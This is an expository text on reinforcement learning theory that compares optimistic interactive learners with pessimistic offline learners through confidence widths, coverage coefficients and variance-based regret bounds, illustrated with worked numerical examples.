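Suppose that 1,000 visits led 999 times to a state worth 20 and once to a state worth 0. The empirical average is 19.98 and the standard deviation is 0.63. At $\delta = 0.01$, the variance term of the Bernstein width is 0.065, and adding it to the average gives 20.045. An optimistic learner might still value the rare state at 20. The average would then be 20 and the standard deviation 0, so the sum would fall to 20. Because a higher next-state value can lower the action value in this way, the step from $\overline V_{h+1}$ to $V^*_{h+1}$ in the proof fails.

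The range term can repair this. Let the width be the larger of a variance term and a range term,

$$b = \max\left\{c_1\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}},\ c_2\frac{BL}{N}\right\},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the next-state values under the empirical model, $B$ is their range and $L$ is the logarithmic factor. If $c_2 \ge c_1^2$, raising a next-state value never lowers the sum of the average and the width. To see this, raise the value of one next state, with estimated probability $p$, by a small amount $\varepsilon$:

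1. The average rises by $p\varepsilon$.
2. The standard deviation falls by at most $p\varepsilon B/\hat\sigma$, so the variance term falls by at most $c_1\sqrt{L/N}\cdot p\varepsilon B/\hat\sigma$.
3. If the variance term is the larger one, then $\hat\sigma \ge (c_2/c_1)B\sqrt{L/N}$, and the fall is at most $(c_1^2/c_2)\,p\varepsilon$. This is no more than the rise in the average.
4. If the range term is the larger one, the width doesn't change at all.

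In the example, with $c_1 = \sqrt2$ and $c_2 = 2$, the range term is 0.21, which exceeds the variance term in both cases. The total now rises from 20.19 to 20.21.

*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) makes this monotonicity a design principle. It treats the action value as a function of the next-state values and requires that the function be at least $Q^*$ when its input is $V^*$ and not fall when its input rises. Optimism follows because $\overline V_{h+1} \ge V^*_{h+1}$ implies $\overline Q_h(\overline V_{h+1}) \ge \overline Q_h(V^*_{h+1}) \ge Q^*_h$.

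Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) adds the variance and range terms instead of taking the larger. Its action values are never below those of a function that has both properties, and the proof needs only this. The resulting constants are large, about 51 on the variance term and 60 on the range term, compared with about 2.8 and 4.7 in UCBVI.

The third term of UCBVI's bonus makes up for any variance the learner could miss because its value estimates are optimistic. To size this term, Azar and colleagues bound how far the optimistic value of a next state can exceed the true one. UCBVI's estimates never rise, so the current excess is at most the average excess over all earlier visits to that state. That average is at most the learner's accumulated regret from the state, measured against its own optimistic estimates, divided by the number of visits. This regret grows roughly as the square root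 of the number of visits, so the excess shrinks roughly as one over that square root. The third term is large enough to cover an excess of that size.

Zhang and colleagues point out that such extra terms lengthen the burn-in. The lower-order term in their bound is smaller than UCBVI's by a factor of $H$.

Exact monotonicity is more than the proof requires. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) uses a bonus with a cutting operation that makes it jump, so a slightly higher next-state value can still lower the sum. Its condition, for any next-state values $v \ge v'$, is

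$$\hat P v + 100\,b(v) \ \ge\ \hat P v' + b(v').$$

The algorithm adds $100\,b$ to its estimates. With $v = \overline V_{h+1}$ and $v' = V^*_{h+1}$, the condition implies that the learner's estimate is at least $\hat P V^*_{h+1} + b(V^*_{h+1})$. An ordinary width is enough to put this lower bound above the true average, so the induction holds. The factor of 100 affects the constants in the regret but not its order.

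The pessimistic induction doesn't have this problem because it evaluates the width at $\underline V_{h+1}$ throughout and replaces $\underline V_{h+1}$ with the larger $V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$ only inside the true average, after the width has cancelled. The shape of the penalty does matter in the discounted version of VI-LCB, which has no last step and repeats one update until the values settle. Its penalty takes the larger of the two terms, with $c_1^2 = c$ and $c_2 = 2c$, so it meets the condition above. Li and colleagues prove that each update with this penalty shrinks the distance between any two sets of action values to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single solution.

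### Three sources of suboptimality

Jin and colleagues split the loss of a learned policy into three parts with an identity that holds for any estimates, whatever the sign of the width. Let $Q_h$ be the learner's estimated action values, $V_h$ the corresponding state values and $\hat\pi$ the policy that attains them. The error of an estimate is the exact one-step calculation minus the estimate:

$$\iota_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + P_h V_{h+1}(s,a) - Q_h(s,a).$$

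A negative $\iota_h$ means that the estimate is too high. The loss from a starting state $s$ is then

$$V_1^*(s) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s) = \underbrace{-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\iota_h\right]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\iota_h\right]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[Q_h(s_h,\pi^*_h(s_h)) - Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi_h(s_h))\right]}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

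Each expectation is over trajectories generated in the true environment by the policy in its subscript. We derive the identity by adding and subtracting the learner's own estimate $V_1$, which lets us write the loss as $(V_1^* - V_1) + (V_1 - V_1^{\hat\pi})$.

The difference $V_1 - V_1^{\hat\pi}$ measures how much the learner overestimates its own policy. Both values are computed with actions from $\hat\pi$, so at each step they differ by $-\iota_h$ plus the average difference at the next step. Expanding that next-step difference in the same way until the end of the episode gives the spurious correlation term.

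The difference $V_1^* - V_1$ measures how much the learner underestimates the optimal policy's value. The optimal policy and $\hat\pi$ may choose different actions, so each step contributes $\iota_h$ for the optimal action and the gap between the learner's estimates for the two actions. The $\iota_h$ terms make up the intrinsic uncertainty, and the gaps make up the optimization error, which is never positive because $\hat\pi$ takes the action with the highest estimate.

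Each induction removes one of the two differences. For the optimistic learner, $V_1^* - \overline V_1 \le 0$, and only the overestimate of its own policy remains. If the width also covers the error for the learner's own values, each $-\iota_h$ is at most $2b_h$: one width that the learner added and one that covers the estimation error. Summing over episodes gives

$$\text{Regret}(K) \le 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}\left[b_h^k(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

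UCBVI's confidence widths cover the estimation error only for $V^*$, so its proof has to bound $(\hat P - P)(\overline V - V^*)$ separately. This increases the constant in the regret bound and adds a lower-order term.

For the pessimistic learner, $\underline V_1 - V_1^{\hat\pi} \le 0$. The optimization error can only help, so the intrinsic uncertainty bounds the whole loss. Each $\iota_h$ is at most $2b_h$, for the same reason as before, and therefore

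$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[b_h(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The two earlier actions, with widths of 0.05 after 1,000 tries and 1.15 after two, show how the bounds differ when there is one state and one step. The optimistic learner's loss in a round is at most twice the width of the action it takes. If it takes the rarely tried action, the bound is 2.3, which is more than it could lose, but the try narrows the interval for the next round. The pessimistic learner's loss is at most twice the width of the best action, whichever action it takes. This bound is 0.1 if the frequently tried action is best and 2.3 if the other one is.

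With optimism, the regret bound depends on the interval widths along the learner's own path. The learner collects data on that path, so wide intervals there shrink, and summing the widths over all episodes gives a regret rate. An offline learner can't collect data to shrink its intervals, but with pessimism its bound depends on the widths along the optimal policy's path, which is fixed by the environment. If the dataset covers that path, missing data about other states doesn't weaken the bound.

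### What PEVI's guarantee requires

Jin and colleagues prove the suboptimality bound for PEVI in a general form. They call a set of widths an uncertainty quantifier if, with probability at least $1-\xi$, the widths cover the error of the learner's one-step estimate for every state, action and step. When the widths cover these errors, the suboptimality from any starting state is at most twice the expected sum of the widths along the optimal policy's path. The theorem doesn't depend on visit counts or require a finite number of states, so applying it to a new class of problems only requires finding widths that are valid and as narrow as possible.

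The theorem doesn't require the dataset to cover every action, and it doesn't limit how far the learned policy can differ from the policy that produced the data. The widths on the right-hand side are computed from the dataset, so poor coverage weakens the bound but doesn't violate the theorem's assumptions.

The data must come from the same environment, with each reward and next state drawn from that environment's probabilities given the current state and action. The data collector may have chosen actions in any way, including by running an interactive learning algorithm that changed its policy as it went.

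The derivation never uses the optimality of $\pi^*$, so any other policy can take its place. This helps when the data miss the best policy. Suppose the optimal policy has a return of 10 per episode and the dataset contains no data on it, but covers another policy with a return of 9, with widths that sum to 0.2 along its path. The pessimistic learner's return is then at most 0.4 below that policy's, and so at most 1.4 below the optimal one.

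### How a rarely tried action wins by luck

Pessimism removes an error term that comes from choosing an action with the same data used to estimate the actions' values. Jin and colleagues show how this error arises in a problem with one state and one step. Each try of action $a$ gives a reward equal to its mean $\mu(a)$ plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. After $N(a)$ tries, the average reward is normally distributed around $\mu(a)$ with variance $1/N(a)$. If every mean is 0, each average is unbiased, but the highest one is positive in expectation because it is the largest of several independent normal draws.

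This bias causes a loss when the actions have different means. Suppose one action has a mean of 0.5 and 1,000 tries, and nine others have a mean of 0 and one try each. The good action's average is very close to 0.5, and the probability that all nine bad actions have averages below 0.5 is 3.6%. In the other 96% of datasets, the learner that compares averages picks a bad action and loses 0.5, and that action's average is about 1.5 too high.

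With a total failure probability of 0.01 split over the ten actions, the confidence width is 3.9 for one try and 0.12 for 1,000 tries. If we subtract these widths from the average payoffs, a bad action is chosen only if its single payoff exceeds about 4.3, which happens in roughly one dataset in 10,000.

Li and colleagues compared VI-LCB with plain value iteration on the same data in a problem with many steps. A gambler bets on up to 100 coin flips that come up heads 45% of the time, and wins on reaching 50 dollars. Over ten runs at each sample size, VI-LCB's policies were closer to optimal, and the advantage was clearest when data were scarce.

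But the penalty in this experiment was much smaller than the one in the theorem. Its constant $c$ was 0.05, while the proof requires at least 16. With a constant of 16 and 50 samples, the range term alone would exceed 100, the maximum penalty, and every action value would drop to zero. The experiment supports subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, but not one as large as the proof requires. Pessimism also isn't always necessary, since plain value iteration works nearly as well on some datasets.

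### What happens with the wrong sign

An optimistic learner with a fixed dataset would do worse than one that compares averages. In the ten-action example, the top of the good action's interval is about 0.62, while the tops of the bad actions' intervals are around 3.9, and the highest is typically about 5.4. The learner picks a bad action in practically every dataset and loses 0.5 per episode for as long as anyone uses its policy. The regret bound still applies in one sense, because the loss is at most twice the width of the chosen action's interval. But the learner chose that action largely because its interval was wide, and no further data will arrive to narrow it.

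An interactive optimistic learner also starts with the bad actions, but it drops each one after about forty tries, as in the earlier two-action example, and loses roughly 180 units of reward in total.

An interactive learner that subtracts the width may never try the better action. Suppose action A always pays 0.5, while action B pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so B is better by 0.2 on average. The learner uses Hoeffding's width at $\delta = 0.01$, which is $\sqrt{2.65/N}$ after $N$ tries. Before it has any data, both pessimistic values are clipped to 0. If it breaks ties in favour of A, A's value becomes positive after eleven tries, while B's remains 0 because the learner has never tried it. The learner therefore plays A in every episode and earns 0.2 less per episode, on average, than it would by playing B.

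Some forced experiments at the start make this less likely but don't prevent it. Let the learner begin with ten tries of each action, which gives both a width of 0.51. To avoid ties, ignore the clipping at 0. The learner then works as follows:

1. The bottom of A's interval is $0.5 - 0.51 = -0.01$.
2. B pays out at most four times in its ten tries with probability 4.7%. In that case its average is at most 0.4 and the bottom of its interval is at most $-0.11$, so the learner plays A.
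3. Every further try of A narrows A's interval and raises its bottom, which approaches 0.5. The interval for B doesn't change, because the learner no longer tries B.
4. The gap between the two bottoms keeps growing, and the learner never returns to B.

This loses 2,000 units of reward over the next 10,000 episodes. Averaged over all possible starts, the regret is at least $0.047 \times 0.2$ per episode, or about 95 over 10,000 episodes. Forcing twenty tries of each action reduces the probability of an unlucky start to 1.7%, but for any fixed number of forced tries, the regret still grows linearly with the number of episodes.

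An optimistic learner recovers from the same unlucky start. If B paid out four times in ten, the top of its interval is 0.915. The top of A's interval starts at 1.01, so the learner plays A first. After six more tries of A, the top of A's interval has fallen to 0.907, which is below B's, so the learner goes back to B.

The suboptimality bound explains why the interactive pessimist cannot recover. In each episode, the pessimist loses at most twice the sum of the widths along the optimal policy's path. If it avoids that path, those widths never shrink and the bound stays the same. A learner that acts on plain estimates, with nothing added or subtracted, can get stuck in a similar way, and Azar and colleagues warn that it may never learn the optimal policy. Occasional random actions would free both learners in a problem with two actions. But in an MDP with many steps, the learner may need a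 long sequence of particular actions to reach the informative states, and Azar and colleagues note that such undirected exploration may take exponentially long.

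## How do visit counts turn interval widths into a learning rate?

Both proofs end with a sum of interval widths, taken along the learner's own path if it is optimistic and along the optimal policy's path if it is pessimistic. To turn this sum into a learning rate, we need to know how large the visit counts are.

Hoeffding's width keeps the calculation short because it depends on the data only through the count. Next-state values lie between 0 and $H$, so without constants and logarithms the width is

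$$b_h(s,a) = \frac{H}{\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ below means "at most, apart from constants and logarithms".

### Interactive learning: each visit narrows the next interval

Take one action in one state at one step. On the first visit the learner has no data, and the width is $H$, the most that any value can be wrong by. On the second visit the count is 1 and the width is still $H$. On the third it is $H/\sqrt2$, and so on. Over $N$ visits the widths add up to

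$$H\left(1 + 1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-1}}\right) \le 2H\sqrt{N}.$$

The inequality follows from comparing the sum with the area under the curve $1/\sqrt x$. After 10,000 visits the widths sum to about $200H$. The average width is then about $0.02H$, twice the width at the last visit, $0.01H$.

The next step is to add up $\sqrt{N_h(s,a)}$ over all states and actions. Every episode makes exactly one visit at each step, so the counts at a step sum to $K$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of square roots with a fixed total is largest when all the terms are equal, which here means $K/(SA)$ visits for each pair:

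$$\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{N_h(s,a)} \le SA\sqrt{\frac{K}{SA}} = \sqrt{SAK}.$$

There are $H$ steps, and each width carries a factor $H$, so

$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim H \cdot H \cdot \sqrt{SAK} = \sqrt{H^4SAK}.$$

The regret bound contains the expected widths under each episode's policy, while the counts record the state-action pairs actually visited. The difference between the expected and realized widths is zero on average, and the widths within one episode sum to at most $H^2$, so a martingale inequality limits the total difference to the order of $H^2\sqrt K$. This is smaller than the main term by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$.

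The second detail is the lower-order term that UCBVI incurs because its width covers the estimation error only for $V^*$. Azar and colleagues give its size for the simple bonus. With a separate transition model for each step, their bound becomes

$$\text{Regret}(K) \le 20H^2L\sqrt{SAK} + 250H^4S^2AL^2,$$

where $L$ is a logarithm. The second term doesn't grow with $K$ except through $L$, but the first term overtakes it only after something like $H^4S^3A$ episodes.

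Every width contains the same logarithm, so it factors out of the sum and remains in the regret bound. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, trace the logarithms in earlier regret bounds to this step. Their algorithm divides by the visit count inside the logarithm, so this factor also shrinks as data accumulate. With widths that use the variance, its expected regret for large $K$ is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ with no logarithm, which is within a constant factor of the smallest regret any method can guarantee.

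### Why the worst case spreads the visits evenly

Cauchy-Schwarz gives the worst case over all possible counts, in which visits are spread evenly over state-action pairs. A learner that quickly settled on one path would visit a single pair at each step, and its widths would sum to about $H^2\sqrt K$, without the factor $\sqrt{SA}$. An optimistic learner may never spread its visits as evenly as the worst case assumes.

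Chen and colleagues analyze a problem with one state and one step, $A$ actions and $T$ rounds. If an action is worse than the best one by $\Delta$, the optimistic learner stops choosing it once its interval is narrower than about $\Delta$. That takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ tries, each of which loses $\Delta$, so the total loss from that action is about $1/\Delta$. The learner can therefore lose more on an action that is hard to tell apart from the best one than on an action that is much worse.

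Each try of an action that is worse by a small gap $\Delta$ loses little reward, but the learner may not have enough rounds to rule the action out, and then the total loss is at most $T\Delta$. The total loss is largest when the gap is about $\sqrt{A/T}$, where these two effects balance. With five actions and 100,000 rounds, this gap is about 0.007. The learner then tries every action about 20,000 times and loses about 700 units of reward, which is $\sqrt{AT}$.

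### Offline learning: the dataset fixes the counts

An offline learner with $K$ independent episodes cannot influence its visit counts. Let $d^b_h(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode in the data visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The count is close to its expected value, $K d^b_h(s,a)$. By the bound that Chen and colleagues use, the count falls below half its expected value with probability at most $\exp(-Kd^b_h(s,a)/8)$, which is under 1% when the expected count is 40.

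Let $d^*_h(s,a)$ be the same probability under the optimal policy. The coverage coefficient compares the two:

$$C^* = \max_{s,a,h}\frac{d^*_h(s,a)}{d^b_h(s,a)},$$

where 0/0 counts as 0. The coefficient cannot be less than 1, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1 at each step and the data cannot visit every pair more often than the optimal policy does. It equals 1 when the data come from the optimal policy itself.

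We can now insert the counts into the pessimistic bound, which weights each width by how often the optimal policy meets it:

1. By the definition of $C^*$, the count satisfies $N_h(s,a) \approx K d^b_h(s,a) \ge K d^*_h(s,a)/C^*$.
2. The width is therefore at most about $H\sqrt{C^*/(K d^*_h(s,a))}$.
3. Multiplying by the weight $d^*_h(s,a)$ leaves $H\sqrt{C^* d^*_h(s,a)/K}$.
4. At each step, the optimal policy takes one action per state, so at most $S$ pairs have positive weight. Their weights sum to 1, and by Cauchy-Schwarz the sum of their square roots is at most $\sqrt S$.
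5. Adding over $H$ steps gives

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \lesssim H\cdot H\sqrt{\frac{SC^*}{K}} = \sqrt{\frac{H^4SC^*}{K}}.$$

Step 3 shows why a rarely visited state-action pair adds little to the error bound. Its interval is wide because its count is small, but the optimal policy rarely visits it. As the pair becomes rarer, its weight shrinks faster than its interval widens.

In step 4, pairs that the optimal policy never visits drop out, so the bound is the same whether the data contain thousands of tries of such a pair or none. The number of actions appears only in the logarithm, where it is needed because all the intervals must hold at once. For the one-state problem, Chen and colleagues bound the loss after $N$ tries by $4\sqrt{C^*\ln(4A/\delta)/N}$. At $\delta = 0.01$, going from 5 actions to 5,000 raises this bound by only 38%.

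In their comparison of earlier methods, Li and colleagues list the same rate for VPVI, a pessimistic algorithm that Yin and Wang published in 2021. Li and colleagues count single transitions instead of episodes, so the rate becomes $H^5SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ transitions for a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$. They list $H^6SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ for an earlier version of VI-LCB by Xie and colleagues. That version splits the episodes into $H$ groups and uses a separate group for each step, which makes every count $H$ times smaller.

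### How large the coverage coefficient gets

Suppose four out of five episodes in a dataset follow the optimal policy and the rest take a different route from the start. Each state-action pair on the optimal path then appears in the data 0.8 times as often as it would under the optimal policy, so $C^* = 1/0.8 = 1.25$.

Suppose instead that the person who produced the data takes the best action with probability 0.8 at every step, and that a single mistake leads off the optimal path permanently. Over ten steps, only 11% of episodes stay on the path to the end, and $C^*$ is 9.3. Both datasets have the same share of good decisions, but in the second one the mistakes compound. The same algorithm and penalty work for both datasets because neither depends on $C^*$.

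Li and colleagues refine the coefficient by limiting the numerator:

$$C^*_{\text{clipped}} = \max_{s,a,h}\frac{\min\{d^*_h(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^b_h(s,a)}.$$

Under the ordinary coefficient, the amount of data required on a pair increases with how often the optimal policy visits it. Clipping stops this increase at a visit frequency of $1/S$ and loosens the bound derived above by at most a factor of two. For pairs with $d^*_h \le 1/S$, the derivation is unchanged. All other pairs on the optimal path have a count of at least about $K/(SC^*_{\text{clipped}})$, so their widths are at most $H\sqrt{SC^*_{\text{clipped}}/K}$, and their weights sum to at most 1. Each group therefore contributes at most $H\sqrt{SC^*_{\text{clipped}}/K}$ per step.

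Unlike $C^*$, the clipped coefficient can be as small as $1/S$. In a discounted example from Li and colleagues, the optimal policy spends nearly all its time in one state and visits each of the other $S-1$ states with frequency $1/S^3$. The data always contain the optimal action and visit each of those other states with frequency $1/S^2$, so the clipped coefficient is $1/(S - 1 + 1/S)$. With 20 states, it is 0.052 while $C^*$ is 1.05, and using the clipped coefficient makes the error bound about 4.5 times smaller. Li and colleagues warn that real data often don't have this structure, because it requires an optimal policy that concentrates on very few states.

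Clipping also helps when the data visit all $SA$ state-action pairs equally often, with frequency $1/(SA)$ at every step. In that case $C^*$ can reach $SA$, but the clipped coefficient is exactly $A$. At every step, the optimal policy visits at least one state with frequency $1/S$ or more, and the clipped ratio there is $(1/S)/(1/(SA)) = A$. No pair has a larger ratio, because clipping caps the numerator at $1/S$.

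### Comparing the two rates

Dividing the regret by the number of episodes puts the two rates on the same scale:

| | Interactive, optimistic | Offline, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per episode | $\sqrt{H^4SA/K}$ | $\sqrt{H^4SC^*/K}$ |

The only difference is that $C^*$ replaces $A$. Both rates contain $H^2$ outside the root, with one factor of $H$ from the range of the values and the other from the number of steps over which the errors add up. Using the variance of the next state's value removes a factor of $\sqrt H$ from each rate.

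As an example, take $H = 10$, $S = 20$, $A = 5$, $K = 100{,}000$ and $C^* = 1.25$. Constants and logarithms aside, the interactive loss is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ per episode, and the offline loss is $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.6$. No policy can lose more than 10. The counts behind these numbers are easy to follow if we assume that visits spread evenly over the states:

| | Interactive, optimistic | Offline, pessimistic |
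|---|---|---|
| Visits to each state at each step | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Visits to the action whose width matters | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Width, $H/\sqrt N$ | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Sum over ten steps | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The factor $A$ accounts for the extra visits needed to find out which action is best. In the worst case, the interactive learner divides its 5,000 visits to a state among five actions that it can't tell apart. The factor $C^*$ accounts for the visits in somebody else's data that the offline learner cannot use because they are away from the optimal path. In this dataset, those are a fifth of the visits.

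To bring the loss down to 1 per episode, the interactive learner needs about a million episodes, and the offline learner needs 250,000. The offline learner benefits from a dataset whose collector already chose the best action four times out of five, even though the data doesn't mark which choices were good. Its smaller episode count therefore doesn't mean that learning from fixed data is easier. With the compounding mistakes described above, $C^*$ is 9.3, and the offline loss is 4.3 instead of 1.6.

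The two numbers also measure slightly different things. The interactive figure averages over the whole history, including the early episodes, when the learner had almost no data. Chen and colleagues use Markov's inequality to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a past policy picked at random loses at most $1/\delta$ times the bound on this average. For 90% confidence, that factor is ten.

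The figures are useful for comparing rates, but they don't predict what a learner would lose. With the constants and logarithm from Azar and colleagues' theorem, the leading term alone comes to more than 1,800 per episode in this example. The subsampling step in Li and colleagues' offline proof would keep only about 740 of the 4,000 visits to each optimal pair at $\delta = 0.01$.

For data close to the optimal policy, $\sqrt{C^*/K}$ can be far larger than the error a learner can achieve. In a one-state problem with $C^* < 2$, the data contain the best action more than half the time, so a learner can pick the most frequent one. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* bounds the probability that this fails. At $C^* = 1.25$ and 100 tries, that probability is at most about $2\times10^{-10}$, while $\sqrt{C^*/K}$ is 0.11. The paper also shows that, with several states,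 the error of pessimistic value iteration falls as $1/N$ when $C^*$ is within $1/N$ of 1, where $N$ is the number of samples.

### Actions with no data

The formula $H/\sqrt N$ and the empirical model are both undefined when the count is zero. Chen and colleagues assign equal probabilities to all next states in that case, but this is only a placeholder, because UCBVI then sets the action's value to $H$ and VI-LCB sets it to 0.

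In interactive learning, this treatment adds little to the regret bound. Each combination of state, action and step has a count of zero only on its first visit, which adds at most $H$. The example has 1,000 such combinations, so together they add at most 10,000 units of reward over all episodes, or 0.1 per episode. This total doesn't grow with $K$, but it does grow with the number of states, so the argument isn't useful in problems so large that the learner rarely sees the same state twice.

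Offline, an untried action adds nothing to the bound if the optimal policy doesn't use it. If the optimal policy does use it, each use adds the full $H$, but a finite $C^*$ limits how often this can happen. When the expected count $Kd^b_h(s,a)$ is of order 1, the optimal policy visits the pair with frequency at most about $C^*/K$. Even if this were true of all 20 states at all ten steps, the total would be at most about $H^2SC^*/K$, or 0.025 in the example.

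When $C^*$ is large, the offline learner can need far more data than the interactive one. Suppose that the best policy needs one particular action out of five at each of ten steps, that any other action leads to a dead end, and that the data come from actions chosen uniformly at random. An episode then follows the whole path with probability $5^{-10}$, so $C^*$ is about 9.8 million. A dataset of 100,000 episodes has about a 1% chance of containing the complete path. The offline bound falls below 10, the largest possible loss, only after about 20 billion episodes. The interactive bound does so after 10,000, because $A$ is still 5. The optimistic learner seeks out untried actions, and each dead end lowers its value estimate for the action that led there.

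If the data never contain a necessary action, $C^*$ is infinite and more episodes from the same source don't help. For example, two environments might differ only in the value of an untried action, which is worth 10 in one and 0 in the other, while the only other action is worth 5 in both. Datasets from the two environments look exactly alike, so a learner must act the same way in both. If its choice isn't random, it loses 5 in one of them. If it flips a fair coin, it loses 2.5 on average in each.

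## Why does using the variance of the value function save a factor of the horizon?

The rates derived so far, $\sqrt{H^4SA/K}$ and $\sqrt{H^4SC^*/K}$, come from Hoeffding widths, which allow the next state's value to fall anywhere between 0 and $H$ at every step. This is too cautious for a whole episode because the total reward is at most $H$, so if one step largely determines the total, later steps can change it only a little. Bernstein widths depend on the next-state variance, and the next-state variances along an episode add up, in expectation, to the variance of the total reward. Using Bernstein widths therefore removes a factor of $\sqrt H$ from both rates.

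### The law of total variance for an episode

Fix a policy $\pi$ and a starting state $s_1$. Let $G$ be the return, the total reward that the policy collects in one episode, and let

$$\sigma_h^2(s,a) = \mathrm{Var}_{s' \sim P_h(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left(V_{h+1}^\pi(s')\right)$$

be the next-state variance of the policy's own value function. The law of total variance for an episode is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^H \sigma_h^2(s_h,a_h)\right] = \mathrm{Var}(G).$$

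The proof tracks a running forecast of the return $G$. When the agent reaches state $s_h$, the forecast is the reward collected so far plus the value of that state, $M_h = r_1 + \dots + r_{h-1} + V_h^\pi(s_h)$. It starts at the expected return $V_1^\pi(s_1)$ and ends at $G$.

1. By the Bellman equation for $\pi$, the value $V_h^\pi(s_h)$ equals $r_h + P_hV_{h+1}^\pi(s_h,a_h)$. The forecast therefore changes at step $h$ by $D_h = V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1}) - P_hV_{h+1}^\pi(s_h,a_h)$.
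2. Given everything up to the action at step $h$, the change $D_h$ is zero on average and has variance $\sigma_h^2(s_h,a_h)$.
3. The changes add up to $G - V_1^\pi(s_1)$, so $\mathrm{Var}(G)$ is the expected square of their sum.
4. Expanding the square gives the terms $D_h^2$ and cross terms $D_iD_j$ with $i < j$. At step $j$ the value of $D_i$ is already settled and $D_j$ is still zero on average, so the cross terms vanish in expectation. The expected squares are the expected next-state variances.

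The return lies between 0 and $H$, so it is always within $H/2$ of the midpoint, and its variance is at most $H^2/4$. If the starting state is random, the same bound holds for the variance averaged over starting states.

Bounding the variance at each step separately gives a much larger total. The value of the next state at step $h$ lies between 0 and $H-h$, so its variance can be as large as $(H-h)^2/4$. These maxima add up to $H(H-1)(2H-1)/24$, or about $H^3/12$. For ten steps the sum is about 71, while the variance of the return is at most 25. For 100 steps the sum is about 82,000, while the variance of the return is at most 2,500.

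The three-day machine example illustrates the identity. Running a good machine on day 1 leads to a state worth 1.7 or 1 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.1225. With probability one half the machine is still good on day 2, and running it leads to a state worth 1 or 0.4, with variance 0.09. Otherwise the operator repairs it, which has a certain outcome and so zero variance. The expected sum of the variances is $0.1225 + 0.045 = 0.1675$. The return itself is 3 or 2.4 with probability one quarter each and 2 with probability one half, and its variance is also 0.1675.

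Azar and colleagues (2017) credit the identity to Munos and Moore (1999), Lattimore and Hutter (2012), and Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013). In *Quantile of Means*, Cassel and Rosenberg (2026) instead trace it to the 2017 paper.

### One coin or many

Two ten-step environments show how the variance can spread over an episode. In both, the first step gives no reward. In the first environment, a single coin flip at the end of step 1 sets the reward of all nine remaining steps to 1 after heads or 0 after tails. In the second, a new coin flip before each remaining step decides whether that step's reward is 1 or 0.

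| Step | One coin at the start | A new coin for each step | Largest variance the range allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.25 | 0.25 | 20.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all ten steps | 20.25 | 2.25 | 71.25 |

With one coin, the state after step 1 is worth 9 or 0. From then on, the state shows how the coin landed, so the next value is certain. With many coins, the state after step 1 is worth 5 or 4, because the eight later flips are worth 4 on average either way. Each flip affects only its own reward. In both cases, the variances of the next value, summed over the steps, equal the variance of the return. That variance is 20.25 for a return of 0 or 9, and 2.25 for the number of heads in nine flips.

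A Hoeffding width does not reflect either pattern. At step 5 it allows for a variance of at least 6.25, although the true variance is 0 in one environment and 0.25 in the other.

The error bounds add up widths, which are proportional to standard deviations. In both coin environments the standard deviations add up to 4.5, in one as a single term of 4.5 and in the other as nine terms of 0.5. The largest standard deviations that the range allows add up to 22.5, which is five times as much. A guarantee for all environments can't save that much. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $H$ standard deviations whose squares add up to $H^2/4$ can have a sum as large as $H^{3/2}/2$, which is 15.8 for ten steps.

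Some environments do have sums that grow at this rate. Suppose a waiting state gives no reward and leads at each step, with probability $1/H$, to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for the rest of the episode. The expected sum of standard deviations is 7.9 for ten steps. For 100 steps it is about 260, compared with 50 in the coin environments and about 2,500 for the largest standard deviations that the range allows. The sum is large because the rare transition greatly changes the remaining reward and can happen at any step. In such environments, using the variance can save only a factor of order $\sqrt H$.

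### The two rates with the variance

We can see the effect on the rates by replacing the width with $\sigma_h/\sqrt{N_h}$. This leaves out constants, logarithms and the range term, and uses the variance of the true value function of the policy on the path.

For the interactive learner, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality splits the sum of widths over all episodes and steps into two factors:

$$\sum_{k,h}\frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{N_h}} \le \sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\sigma_h^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{k,h}\frac{1}{N_h}}.$$

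The first sum is at most about $KH^2/4$ by the law of total variance. In the second, each combination of state, action and step contributes $1 + 1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$, which grows only logarithmically. Cassel and Rosenberg bound the second sum by $SAH\ln(8K)$. Therefore

$$\text{Regret}(K) \lesssim \sqrt{KH^2}\,\sqrt{SAH} = \sqrt{H^3SAK}.$$

A Hoeffding width puts $H^2$ in place of every $\sigma_h^2$. The first sum is then $KH^3$, and the result is the old rate $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$.

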